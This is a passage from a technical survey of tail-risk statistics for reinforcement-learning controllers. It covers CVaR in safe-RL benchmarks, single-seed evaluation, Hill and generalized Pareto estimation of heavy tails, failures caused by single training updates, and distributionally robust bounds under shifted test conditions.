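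Most of these algorithms limit only the mean cost. A controller with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, but its CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is 100. Tetteh and Fleming call a controller tail-safe if this CVaR is at most 25. They tested every finished controller on 100 episodes, took the mean cost of the ten worst, and averaged the results over runs. The table shows the results for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with hazards.

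| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Mean cost | CVaR of the worst 10% | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
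| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

None of these results is tail-safe. The largest multiple, 18.2, comes from a single run, but it is probably not a fluke, because three runs of the same algorithm on the same task averaged 475 in a later comparison. The paper's title fits only the CPO row, because all the other algorithms also exceeded the budget on average.

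The later comparison covers four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks. In the locomotion tasks, the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit. The comparison also includes OQ-SAC, a version of SAC that Tetteh and Fleming adapted to explore optimistically and penalize actions with a high predicted tail cost.

SAC-Lagrangian's average CVaRs on HalfCheetah and Hopper each combine safe controllers with very unsafe ones. On HalfCheetah, the CVaR was 597 ± 425 over three runs. A 95% interval for the mean would extend from about −700 to 1,900, well beyond the possible range of costs, which is 0 to 1,000. But with three runs and a bounded cost, the mean and standard deviation almost determine the individual results. One run must have had a CVaR of about 10 or less, and the other two must have been between 780 and 1,000. On Hopper, the CVaR was 97 ± 137, so two runs must have been near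 zero and the third near 290.

The episode affects the result on HalfCheetah too. Tetteh and Fleming tested one SAC-Lagrangian controller on 200 episodes and found separate groups of low and high costs, with costs above 250 in 85 episodes. Some training runs produced unsafe controllers, and at least one of those controllers was unsafe only in some episodes.

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in all three runs on each of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. This is weak evidence that it is more reliable than SAC-Lagrangian, which was safe in one of three runs on HalfCheetah. If the two methods were equally reliable and four of their six runs on that task were safe, all three OQ-SAC runs would be safe 20% of the time by chance. Two simplified variants of OQ-SAC were also safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, bringing the total to nine safe runs out of nine on each task. These results are stronger evidence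 that a controller can be tail-safe on these tasks than that OQ-SAC is the best way to train one.

On Walker2d, OQ-SAC was safe in four of five training runs. Tetteh and Fleming require every run to be safe, so OQ-SAC failed with five runs while SAC-Lagrangian passed with three. With only three of its five runs, chosen at random, OQ-SAC would have passed 40% of the time. The failing run was also close to the limit, with a CVaR of 28.3. The costs of its ten worst episodes added up to 283, so reducing one of them by 33 would have made the run tail-safe.

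The navigation results are much more certain. The means and standard deviations reported in the later comparison imply that at least 35 of its 36 navigation runs exceeded the budget. Eight of the twelve averages were more than ten times the budget. More seeds probably wouldn't change the conclusion that these algorithms are unsafe on these tasks. But all the controllers for a task faced the same 100 random layouts, so the exact sizes of the tails depend partly on those layouts.

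Tetteh and Fleming also tried four ways of tightening the safety constraint, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration. They measured 17 configurations on PointGoal1, including one without a constraint, and none was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. This consistent pattern supports a general conclusion about the four approaches, but one seed is too few to rule out any single configuration.

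Their final experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, again with one training run per setting.

| Hazards | Mean return | Episodes within budget | CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Without the two-hazard row, the CVaR rises steadily with the number of hazards. With two hazards, the controller earned almost nothing, and its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. This could have been a bad training run, but so could the run with 16 hazards, whose return also collapsed. Using the same seed throughout doesn't solve the problem, because Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that shared their starting weights and first experiences, even on the same task. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that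 the experiment can't establish a systematic effect.

### An earlier measure of spread within a run

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) argue that researchers should report how much a fixed controller's returns vary. Their example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. Its average return could equal that of a robot that always cooks a decent breakfast, but most people would prefer the second robot.

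They trained controllers for Ant and HalfCheetah with ten seeds per algorithm, added various kinds of noise, and ran each controller for 256 episodes. They measured the spread of the returns by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the returns from their median. On Ant with noisy actions, the MAD was 119 for SAC but 0.9 for evolution strategies, which learn by making random changes to the controller's weights and moving the weights towards the changes that score better.

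Flageat and colleagues compare controllers by subtracting a multiple of the MAD from the mean return. The choice of multiple can reverse a ranking. On Ant with random starting states, SAC had a higher mean return (7,269) than evolution strategies (5,306). With a multiple of 2,000, SAC's score fell to 3,646, below the 4,627 for evolution strategies.

However, the MAD is a poor measure of the tail. If the first robot's good breakfasts all score the same, its MAD is zero, because more than half of its returns equal the median. For SAC on Ant with noisy actions, the MAD is 119. A normal distribution with that MAD would have a standard deviation of about 180, but the paper's results imply one of about 1,600, so a minority of episodes must have had returns far from the median.

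Flageat and colleagues also tried the interquartile range and found that it varied more between seeds than the MAD did, especially for SAC and another algorithm, TD3, partly because the interquartile range is larger. Still, each trained controller has its own spread of returns, and running 256 episodes with one controller measures the spread only for that controller.

### When is one run enough?

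Some researchers justify using a single seed by showing that results vary little within it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, makes this argument about a technique for generating text faster with language models. The technique's performance had a standard deviation of only 0.082 across prompts and changed by 1.6 percentage points across sampling settings, so Verma considers one seed sufficient for an estimate within about 2 points.

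This reasoning can work for the average performance of one finished system. With m episodes, the standard error of a controller's own mean is σ_W/√m, which is small if σ_W is small or m is large. For the mean of the training method, it is

√(σ_B² + σ_W²/m)

and a single run provides no estimate of σ_B. Verma suggests that small variation within a trial can show that the variation between seeds must be small, but the two are separate quantities. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeated tests of an agent always agreed, yet the scores of different training runs could still split into two groups. Verma does reject single seeds for claims that training improved accuracy or that a method is stable across runs.

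Similar training records don't solve the problem either. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, two runs had average training success rates of 38% and 37% but succeeded in 53% and 39% of evaluation episodes. Evidence about σ_B has to come from other runs, perhaps from earlier work with the same algorithm on similar tasks.

A single training run can be enough to estimate one controller's worst-case performance, provided the controller is tested in enough episodes. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) ran simulated tests of the controller they had used on a real mountain-bike trail, with 4,000 robots at each of five difficulty levels. It survived 99% of rides at the easiest level and 91% at the hardest. If the rides were independent, the margin of error at the hardest level would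 be about 0.9 percentage points.

Each level had about 170 stretches of terrain, with roughly 24 rides on each, so the true margin is probably wider. If differences between stretches accounted for a tenth of the variance, the 4,000 rides would give as much information as about 1,230 independent ones, and the margin would be 1.6 points. That is still precise enough to show that this controller fails in roughly one ride in eleven at the hardest level in simulation.

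The best alternative used one controller to steer and another to carry out the steering commands. It survived 85% of rides at the easiest level and 46% at the hardest. The difference between these particular controllers is far too large to be due to chance differences between episodes. Jenelten and colleagues also conclude that passing commands between two controllers limits reliability at high speed. That conclusion is about a way of designing and training controllers, so supporting it would require several training runs of each design, however many robots they simulate.

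## How can a heavy tail be told from a separate group of failures?

An engineer who tests one controller in hundreds or thousands of episodes has enough data to study the shape of its tail and ask whether the worst episodes form a separate group, such as falls, or belong to a heavy tail.

### What a fixed range rules out

A bounded quantity, such as a return between 0 and 1,000, can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Its skewness is also limited, and *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments* (2023) gives the limit for a score with a known minimum. The walking runs of Bjorck and colleagues had a mean return of 769 and a standard deviation of 350, so with a minimum of zero their skewness could not be below −1.74, no matter how the failed runs were distributed.

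A cost with no cap can have a heavy tail, such as the largest distance between a robot and its planned path, or the time a robot takes when there is no time limit. But many costs that look uncapped have a limit. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the cost, the total can't exceed 1,000.

When data are capped at a high value, the tail below the cap may still follow a power law. *Asymptotic normality of Hill Estimator for truncated data* (2010) studies a way to estimate the tail index from such data, using the sample itself to choose how many of the largest values to include. The method's guarantees are for very large samples.

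### Plotting the tail

Suppose the engineer removes the 60-second cap, so each crossing runs until the robot reaches the far side of the room. With one controller, the robot sometimes loses its way and wanders, occasionally for a long time. With the other, it sometimes falls and needs about half a minute to get up. The engineer tests each controller in 500 episodes. With each, 25 crossings take longer than 20 seconds and the next slowest takes exactly 20.

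The wandering controller's slowest crossings, in seconds, are

102, 72, 59, 51, 46, 42, 39, 36, 34, 32, 31, 29, 28, 27, 26, 25, 25, 24, 23, 23, 22, 22, 21, 21, 21

The falling controller's are

59, 58, 57, 56, 56, 55, 54, 53, 52, 51, 27, 26, 25, 24, 24, 23, 23, 22, 22, 22, 21, 21, 21, 21, 21

The first list follows a power law with a tail index of 2, and the second contains ten falls. The CVaR of the worst 5% is nearly the same for both, at 35.2 seconds for the wandering controller and 35.8 for the falling one.

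A **tail plot** shows the share of costs above x, with both axes logarithmic. For a Pareto distribution,

log P(X > x) = α log m − α log x

so the plot is a straight line with slope −α. An exponential tail bends downwards on these axes, but it is straight if only the probability axis is logarithmic. A failing group produces a flat stretch followed by a steep drop.

A **mean-excess plot** shows how far costs above a threshold u exceed it on average:

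e(u) = E[X − u | X > u]

e(u) is the same at every threshold u for an exponential distribution, rises in a straight line for a power law with a finite mean, and falls to zero as u approaches the maximum of a bounded distribution.

| Threshold (seconds) | Wandering: episodes above | Wandering: mean excess | Falling: episodes above | Falling: mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 15.2 | 25 | 15.8 |
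| 30 | 11 | 19.5 | 10 | 25.1 |
| 40 | 6 | 22.0 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 4 | 21.0 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 2 | 27.0 | 0 | – |

For the wandering controller, doubling the threshold from 20 to 40 seconds cuts the number of episodes above it to about a quarter, as expected for a tail index of 2. For the falling controller, the number stays at ten for thresholds from 30 to 50 seconds and then drops to zero. Its mean excess rises at first, as it would for a heavy tail, but then falls by one second for every second added to the threshold, because the same ten falls remain above it.

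The mean-excess plot is less reliable for the wandering controller. With a tail index of 2, the true mean excess equals the threshold, so the values in the column should be 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The observed values are too low because much of the true average comes from very large costs that a sample of 500 episodes rarely includes.

### The Hill estimator

The **Hill estimator** turns the slope of the tail plot into a number. Sort the costs from largest to smallest and call them X₁, X₂ and so on. For the k largest costs, calculate

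H = (1/k) Σ (from i = 1 to k) of ln(Xᵢ / Xₖ₊₁)

The estimated tail index is 1/H. Some papers, including *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017), use "tail index" for the quantity that H estimates, so a larger index in those papers means a heavier tail.

For the wandering controller with k = 25, the estimator divides each of the 25 costs by 20 seconds, takes logarithms and averages them. This gives H = 0.469 and a tail index of 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

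*Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the standard deviation of the estimated tail index as α/√k in large samples, so its relative error is about 1/√k. If the tail is the worst 5% of episodes, a 20% error requires 25 tail values from 500 episodes, and a 10% error requires 100 tail values from 2,000 episodes. Even with 25 tail values, the approximate 95% interval for the wandering controller is 1.3 to 2.9. The variance is infinite for an index of 2 or less, so this interval doesn't establish whether the variance is finite.

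If the unit is a training run, getting the same 20% error takes 500 runs. Tanaka and Mahmood's 100 runs per task would give only five tail values and a relative error of about 45%.

The falling controller also has an estimated index of 2.1 at k = 25, although its tail isn't a power law. The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of numbers that are at least 1, so it gives a positive index for almost any data, including data from a bounded distribution. The estimator assumes that the tail is heavy, and a **Hill plot**, which shows the estimate for many values of k, helps test that assumption.

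| Tail values used (k) | Wandering: tail index | Falling: tail index |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 26 |

The estimate is fairly stable for the wandering controller. For the falling controller, it drops to 1.4 and then jumps to 26, because the five worst falls all took nearly the same time.

A plot can be unstable even when there are no separate groups. Using too few tail values makes the estimate noisy, while using too many brings in ordinary costs that don't follow the power law. Some heavy-tailed distributions never produce a clear level stretch, and *Inference about the tail of a distribution* (2010) mentions the nickname "horror Hill plots" for such cases.

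The estimator can overstate the tail index even when the sample is large. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* tests it on samples of 10,000 values from distributions with a tail index below 2. When the true index was close to 2, the estimates were too high, and one estimate from the far tail was 2.07. That estimate could have led an analyst to conclude that the variance was finite when it was infinite.

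### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

A **generalized Pareto distribution** can describe heavy, exponential and bounded tails, so fitting one doesn't assume the answer in advance. The engineer chooses a high threshold u and models the excesses above it. The probability that an excess is larger than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail:

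- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. The mean is finite only if ξ < 1, and the variance only if ξ < 1/2.
- If ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential. A few formally heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, also have a limiting shape of zero.
- If ξ is negative, the cost has a maximum of u + σ/|ξ|.

A theorem from the 1970s justifies the model by showing that, for a broad class of distributions, the excesses above a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. A threshold high enough for the approximation to hold may leave little data.

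Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate the two parameters from the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = ½(1 − Ȳ²/S²) and σ = Ȳ(1 − ξ)

The estimated shape is zero when the standard deviation of the excesses equals their mean, and positive when the standard deviation is larger. For the wandering controller, the mean excess above 20 seconds is 15.2 and the standard deviation is 18.6, so the estimate of ξ is 0.17. This is far below the true value of 0.5, partly because the method requires a finite variance and the true distribution's is infinite. The maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the observed data most probable, is 0.27 with a standard error of about 0.25. Twenty-five tail values are therefore too few to rule out an exponential tail (ξ = 0), even though the data follow a power law.

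The Hill estimate had a smaller error only because it assumed a power law. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of tail values. If ξ is 0.5, reducing that error to 0.1 takes 225 tail values, or 4,500 episodes if the tail is the worst 5%.

The main attraction of the fit is that it can estimate costs beyond the observed data. If a share P(X > u) of costs exceeds the threshold, the CVaR of the worst share q is

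u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(X > u)/q

For the worst 0.1% of crossings, s is 0.05/0.001 = 50. The fit with ξ = 0.17 gives 119 seconds for the wandering controller, while the plain estimate is the worst observed value, 102 seconds. The fit is closer to the true value of 283 seconds, but still much too low.

For the falling controller, the same method gives ξ = 0.01, an almost exponential tail, and a CVaR of 99 seconds for the worst 0.1%. None of its ten falls took longer than 59 seconds. The method fits the falls as the start of a longer tail, so it predicts times far above any the controller produces.

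### Why kurtosis can't reveal a heavy tail in five runs

Sample kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential one, and people often use it as a quick measure of heavy tails.

Small samples limit how high kurtosis can go. *Skewness-Kurtosis* (2025) gives limits that depend on the sample size. Among n values, kurtosis is highest when all but one are identical, which gives (n² − 3n + 3)/(n − 1). For five values this is 3.25, barely above the normal distribution's 3. Four runs at 12 seconds and one at 13 have this kurtosis, and so do four runs at 12 seconds and one at a million. With ten values the maximum is 8.1, while even the light-tailed exponential distribution has a kurtosis of 9.

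Larger samples remove this limit, but a power law with an index of 4 or less has infinite kurtosis, so the sample kurtosis never converges as data accumulate.

Kurtosis and skewness together can help detect separate groups. *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) shows that kurtosis minus squared skewness is at least 1 for any distribution and at least 189/125, or 1.512, for any distribution with a single peak. A true value below 1.512 therefore implies more than one peak. For the ten walking-robot runs with two failures near 50 seconds, the sample value is 1.05. This is consistent with two groups but isn't strong evidence for them, since a single extreme outlier in a small sample also gives a value close to 1. A value above 1.512 doesn't rule out separate groups, because some distributions with several peaks also have values that high.

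### When a mixture passes for a power law

The falling controller is easy to recognize because no crossing took between 27 and 51 seconds. Under a power law with a tail index of 2, a crossing longer than 27 seconds has a probability of (27/51)² = 0.28 of taking at least 51. The probability that all ten such crossings do is 0.28¹⁰, or about 3 in a million. The engineer picked the most striking of 25 gaps after seeing the data, so a cautious analysis multiplies this probability by 25, which still gives less than 1 in 10,000.

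The check needs several failures. With only one fall, at 51 seconds, the gap would have had a probability of 28%, which is unremarkable. With these numbers, it takes five falls to bring the probability below 5% after the correction.

Some mixtures have no gap. Suppose the time a robot loses in an episode comes from one of three exponential distributions. In 90% of episodes it loses an average of 3 seconds through ordinary hesitation, in 9% it stumbles and loses an average of 12, and in 1% it falls and loses an average of 48. The table compares this mixture with a power law with an index of 1.77.

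| Time lost | Share of episodes above, mixture | Share of episodes above, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 20 seconds | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 40 seconds | 0.76% | 0.68% |
| 80 seconds | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 160 seconds | 0.036% | 0.059% |
| 320 seconds | 0.001% | 0.017% |

The power law and the mixture are almost the same from 10 to 80 seconds, although the mixture is light-tailed. They differ clearly only at 320 seconds, where the power law predicts 13 times as many episodes as the mixture. In 500 episodes, the engineer would expect one loss of more than 80 seconds, so no plot or estimator could reliably tell the two apart.

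The best evidence then comes from watching recordings of the 25 worst episodes. The engineer can record what went wrong in each and plot the costs separately for each cause. In this example, each cause would have an exponential tail, and the apparent power law would disappear. If the costs of wandering episodes alone still followed a straight line on logarithmic axes, a heavy tail would be more plausible. The engineer should write down the categories before looking at the costs, to avoid defining the groups by the gaps between costs.

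### How one training update can cause a failure

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, show how much inspecting failures can reveal that a histogram doesn't. They studied how a controller's return changes after one more training update. Each update depends on a randomly chosen batch of experience, so the same controller can change in many slightly different ways.

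They took 600 controllers from training with TD3, SAC and PPO, using 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per run. They made 1,000 copies of each controller, applied one update to each copy and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The simulator was deterministic and the starting state was fixed, so differences in return came only from the updates. The main tests used four simulated robots from Brax, a physics simulator.

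Rahn and colleagues measured the bad tail by counting returns below half of the most common return. For many controllers, up to roughly 10% of updates led to unexpectedly poor returns. Controllers with similar average returns could have very different tails. For example, two SAC controllers for a one-legged hopping robot had similar returns, but one hopped with a curved, sometimes faster movement that often failed after an update, while the other stayed upright and was stable.

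Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failed episodes. For each robot, they selected ten TD3 controllers that were prone to failure. From each controller's updated copies, they paired one whose return was within 10% of the average with one whose return was less than half of the most common value. In nearly every pair, the two copies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The two-legged Walker2d robot fell, which ended its episode. HalfCheetah got stuck but sometimes recovered.

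Rahn and colleagues call many of these distributions "long-tailed", but the low returns come from a distinct kind of event. Even so, the failed and normal returns may have no gap between them. A robot that falls after 300 of 1,000 steps gets about 30% of its usual return, and one that falls after 700 gets about 70%. If falls can happen at any time, the returns from failed episodes spread across the whole range below the normal return, and a histogram alone could suggest one distribution with a long tail.

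These results also affect how to interpret a bad training run. If each controller has a 10% chance of being ruined by its last update, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five runs will end badly, even though the same runs might have looked fine one update earlier.

Failures were also common when Rahn and colleagues started Ant and Walker2d from other states. Controllers trained to copy the TD3 controllers by imitation, instead of by reinforcement learning, were no more stable on average. In four Atari games, returns also varied widely after single updates, but the distributions had different shapes and the measure of the bad tail described them less well.

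Rahn and colleagues tried to make controllers more stable by rejecting any update that worsened the CVaR of the returns after a further update. Within 40 updates, this reduced the share of very poor returns more than ordinary TD3 training did.

In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) retested this method with PPO on the same four robots, using ten seeds. They also tested an alternative in which part of the training algorithm predicts the whole distribution of returns, and a penalty discourages high kurtosis in that prediction. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after an update.

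| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Rejecting updates | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2d | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Rejecting updates reduced the spread by 12% to 20% on three robots but increased it by 40% on HalfCheetah. The kurtosis penalty had larger effects in the same directions. The limit for samples of five doesn't apply here because the algorithm calculates kurtosis from 51 predicted quantiles. These results confirm that the spread after an update can be large and that training can change it. They are weaker evidence about failures, since the standard deviation can shrink even if the robot falls just as often.

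*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) changes a controller's weights at random instead of through training updates. It tests 64 altered copies of each controller to find how large the changes must be before half of the copies can no longer solve the task. Controllers trained by evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO controllers did, depending on how the paper defined losing a solution.

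### Using extreme value theory during training

Some training algorithms also use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the generalized Pareto fit, to learn from rare, very bad outcomes without waiting for many to occur.

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fit the distribution to costs above the average. They require the average cost plus a high quantile of the fitted excesses to stay within a budget of 25. The method also replays extreme experiences more often. With six seeds on each of eight simulated tasks, it kept costs within the budget after early training and earned competitive returns. It scored best on seven of the eight tasks on a combined measure of return and violations, though its lead on several was small.

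Gao and colleagues found that the generalized Pareto distribution fitted the costs better than a normal distribution did. This is a weak test, because a normal distribution fits skewed costs poorly. They didn't check whether the generalized Pareto distribution gave more accurate quantiles than empirical quantiles. They also report that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones. They used the average cost as the threshold, which makes a poor fit more likely because the theory applies only above a high threshold.

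The method satisfied the constraint with as few as 10 fitted samples on one task and with more than 20 on another. But with 10 samples, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.3, too large to tell a moderately heavy tail from a bounded one. Satisfying the constraint therefore doesn't show that the fitted tail was accurate, and adding any positive margin to the average cost makes a controller more cautious. Replacing the fitted margin with a constant one also satisfied the constraint but lowered returns, which is more specific evidence for the method.

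Pérez Mendoza and Godin compared CVaR estimates from a generalized Pareto fit with empirical estimates. Their controller is a neural network that trades a stock every day for 63 days to offset possible losses on an option, in a simulated market with rare price jumps. They trained one version to minimize the empirical CVaR of the worst 0.1% of losses and another to minimize the CVaR from the fit. If no threshold passed a goodness-of-fit test, the second version used the empirical CVaR instead.

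Over four training runs, the fitted version improved faster and varied less than the empirical version during about the first 15 passes through the data, but the two were similar after about 20. They also performed almost equally on 100,000 new market scenarios, with 95th-percentile losses of 6.2 for the empirical version and 6.1 for the fitted one.

The difference appeared in 3,000 scenarios chosen because the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. The empirical version had a mean loss of 17.5 and a 95th percentile of 49.2, compared with 10.0 and 35.5 for the fitted version. The fitted version still did better when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training scenarios from 50,000 to 400,000, so the result is less likely to be luck. They caution that the gain applies to the selected scenarios and doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

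Even their smallest training set, with 50,000 scenarios, was large by the standards of robot testing. It had 500 losses above the 99th percentile, the highest threshold the method considers, whereas an engineer with 500 test episodes would have five.

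## What does a change in test conditions do to the tail?

A tail estimate applies only to the conditions tested, however many episodes were run. A robot that crossed mostly dry floors in testing may later work in a wetter building. An engineer can calculate how bad the results could get for a given amount of change, or test again under changed conditions.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

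A controller trained in an idealized environment can fail catastrophically after small changes, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns. Distributional robustness turns this worry into a calculation. Let P be the distribution of episodes in testing, and let U be a set of distributions close to P. For a fixed controller with cost X, the worst expected cost is

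max (over Q in U) of E_Q[X]

The answer depends on how researchers define "close". Three definitions are common.

Under a **bounded density ratio**, any type of episode can be more frequent in use than in the tests, up to a fixed factor. If the factor is 5 and 4% of the test crossings were on wet floors, up to 20% of the crossings in use could be on wet floors.

The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance** limits an average change in frequency instead of the largest one:

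D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/P(i))

A rare type of episode can then become many times more frequent, provided that most of the distribution stays much as it was.

The **Wasserstein distance** is the average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. Computing it requires choosing how to measure the distance between two conditions, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of plausible shifts as the central question. If the distance between two conditions is their difference in floor friction, lowering friction by 0.05 on every floor gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.05, and so does lowering it by 0.5 on a tenth of the floors.

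The density ratio and the KL distance only change how often the tested conditions occur. The Wasserstein distance also allows conditions that nobody tested.

### CVaR as a worst-case mean

If any type of episode may become up to 1/α times as frequent, the worst mean cost is exactly the CVaR of the worst share α. To see why, give each episode i a cost xᵢ and a probability pᵢ in testing. The task is to choose new probabilities qᵢ that maximize

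Σ qᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α

Moving probability from a lower-cost episode to a higher-cost one raises the mean cost, so in the worst case the highest-cost episodes reach their probability limits one after another until the total is 1. Each limit is 1/α times the episode's original probability, so the original probabilities of these episodes add up to α. Because these probabilities all grew by the same factor, the new mean is the ordinary mean cost over the worst share α of episodes. The last episode may count only in part, as in CVaR. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the same formula but writes the worst share as 1 − α.

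The ten costs from 8 to 40 seconds confirm this. Each has a probability of 10%. For the worst 20%, the limit is five times that, so the 40 and the 18 take half the probability each and the mean is 29 seconds. For the worst 25%, the limit is 40%, which gives

0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 18 + 0.2 × 15 = 26.2

Both results match the CVaRs calculated earlier. If the ten costs were the whole test distribution, an engineer could therefore promise a mean of at most 29 seconds as long as no type of episode becomes more than five times as frequent. If only a tenth of the robot's work shifts in this way, the worst mean is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 29 = 16.4 seconds.

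### How far a 1% failure rate can rise

Suppose a controller fails in 1% of test episodes. With a density ratio of at most 5, the failure rate can rise to 5%. With a KL distance of at most 0.1, the highest failure rate q satisfies

q ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.99) = 0.1

The solution is q = 0.0805, or about 8%, since 0.168 − 0.068 = 0.1. The equation has only two terms because, in the worst case, all failures become more frequent by the same factor and all successes become less frequent by another.

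| Failure rate in tests | Highest rate, density ratio up to 5 | Highest rate, KL distance up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 26% |

Within the KL limit, a failure rate of 0.1% can grow 37-fold, while a rate of 10% can grow less than threefold. The result also depends on the order of the two distributions. If P and Q are swapped in the definition of KL divergence, the 1% rate can rise to about 13%.

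Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, use a KL limit k to choose between walking controllers for a humanoid robot before trying them on the real machine. To simplify the calculation, they impose a stricter condition, Σ Q(i)²/P(i) − 1 ≤ k, which guarantees that the KL distance is at most k but excludes some distributions that the KL limit would allow. With k = 0.1, a 1% failure rate can then rise only to 4.1%. Unless some probability falls to zero, the worst mean cost under this condition is

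mean + √k × standard deviation

The method therefore ranks controllers by their average cost plus a penalty for spread. For the ten costs, this sum is 17.8 seconds, compared with 19.5 seconds for the full KL set.

Khor and Weng report that this ranking predicts real performance better than the simulator's average does. They also offer a proof that it should predict at least as well, but the proof assumes that moving to the worst case reduces the variance of the score. That assumption fails in the 1% example, where the variance of the failure indicator rises from 0.010 to 0.040, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

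### Conditions that nobody sampled

The first row of the table shows the main weakness of reweighting. If the controller never fails under the test distribution, it never fails under any distribution within a finite KL distance or density ratio of it, however large the limit.

A failure that the tests could have produced but missed by chance is a smaller problem, because its rate can still be bounded. As shown earlier, 299 clean episodes give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If the conditions in use are within a KL distance of 0.1 of the test conditions, the bound rises to 8%. These bounds don't cover conditions that the tests excluded.

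The Wasserstein distance does allow conditions that were absent from testing. Suppose a robot falls whenever friction is 0.35 or less, and 5% of the test floors have a friction of 0.40 while the rest have more, so it never falls in testing. Lowering the friction of that 5% by 0.05 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, but the robot then falls in 5% of its crossings.

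A Wasserstein shift can also affect the tail far more than the mean. Suppose the ten costs themselves may move by an average of 1 second. Their mean can rise from 15 to 16 seconds, while the CVaR of the worst 20% can rise from 29 to 34, because the whole change can fall on the two highest costs and raise each by 5 seconds. The CVaR of the worst 10% can rise from 40 to 50. In general, a shift of distance ε can raise the CVaR of the worst share α by up to ε/α. *Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems* (2023) derives this result for costs that depend linearly on the uncertain quantities.

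Engineers usually measure the distance between distributions of conditions, such as friction, so they also need to know how fast the cost changes with those conditions. If the cost changes by at most L seconds per unit of friction, a shift of Wasserstein distance ε raises the mean cost by at most Lε. But a fall makes the cost jump, so there may be no finite L. None of these calculations gives the size of the real shift.

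### A peg-in-hole controller under stress

Experiments that change the test conditions don't require choosing a distance. *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani, 2026) studies a simulated controller that pushes a peg into a socket. People designed the controller's structure, and a search algorithm chose 14 settings, such as speeds and gains. The researchers ran the search with eight seeds, scoring candidates on eight easy "nominal" scenarios and eight harder "development" ones. They then tested each result on 400 new scenarios from each of three distributions, including a "stress" distribution withheld from the search.

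| | Nominal | Development | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.12–0.35 | 0.35–0.55 | 0.55–0.80 |
| Clearance on each side (mm) | 0.35–0.70 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.10–0.20 |
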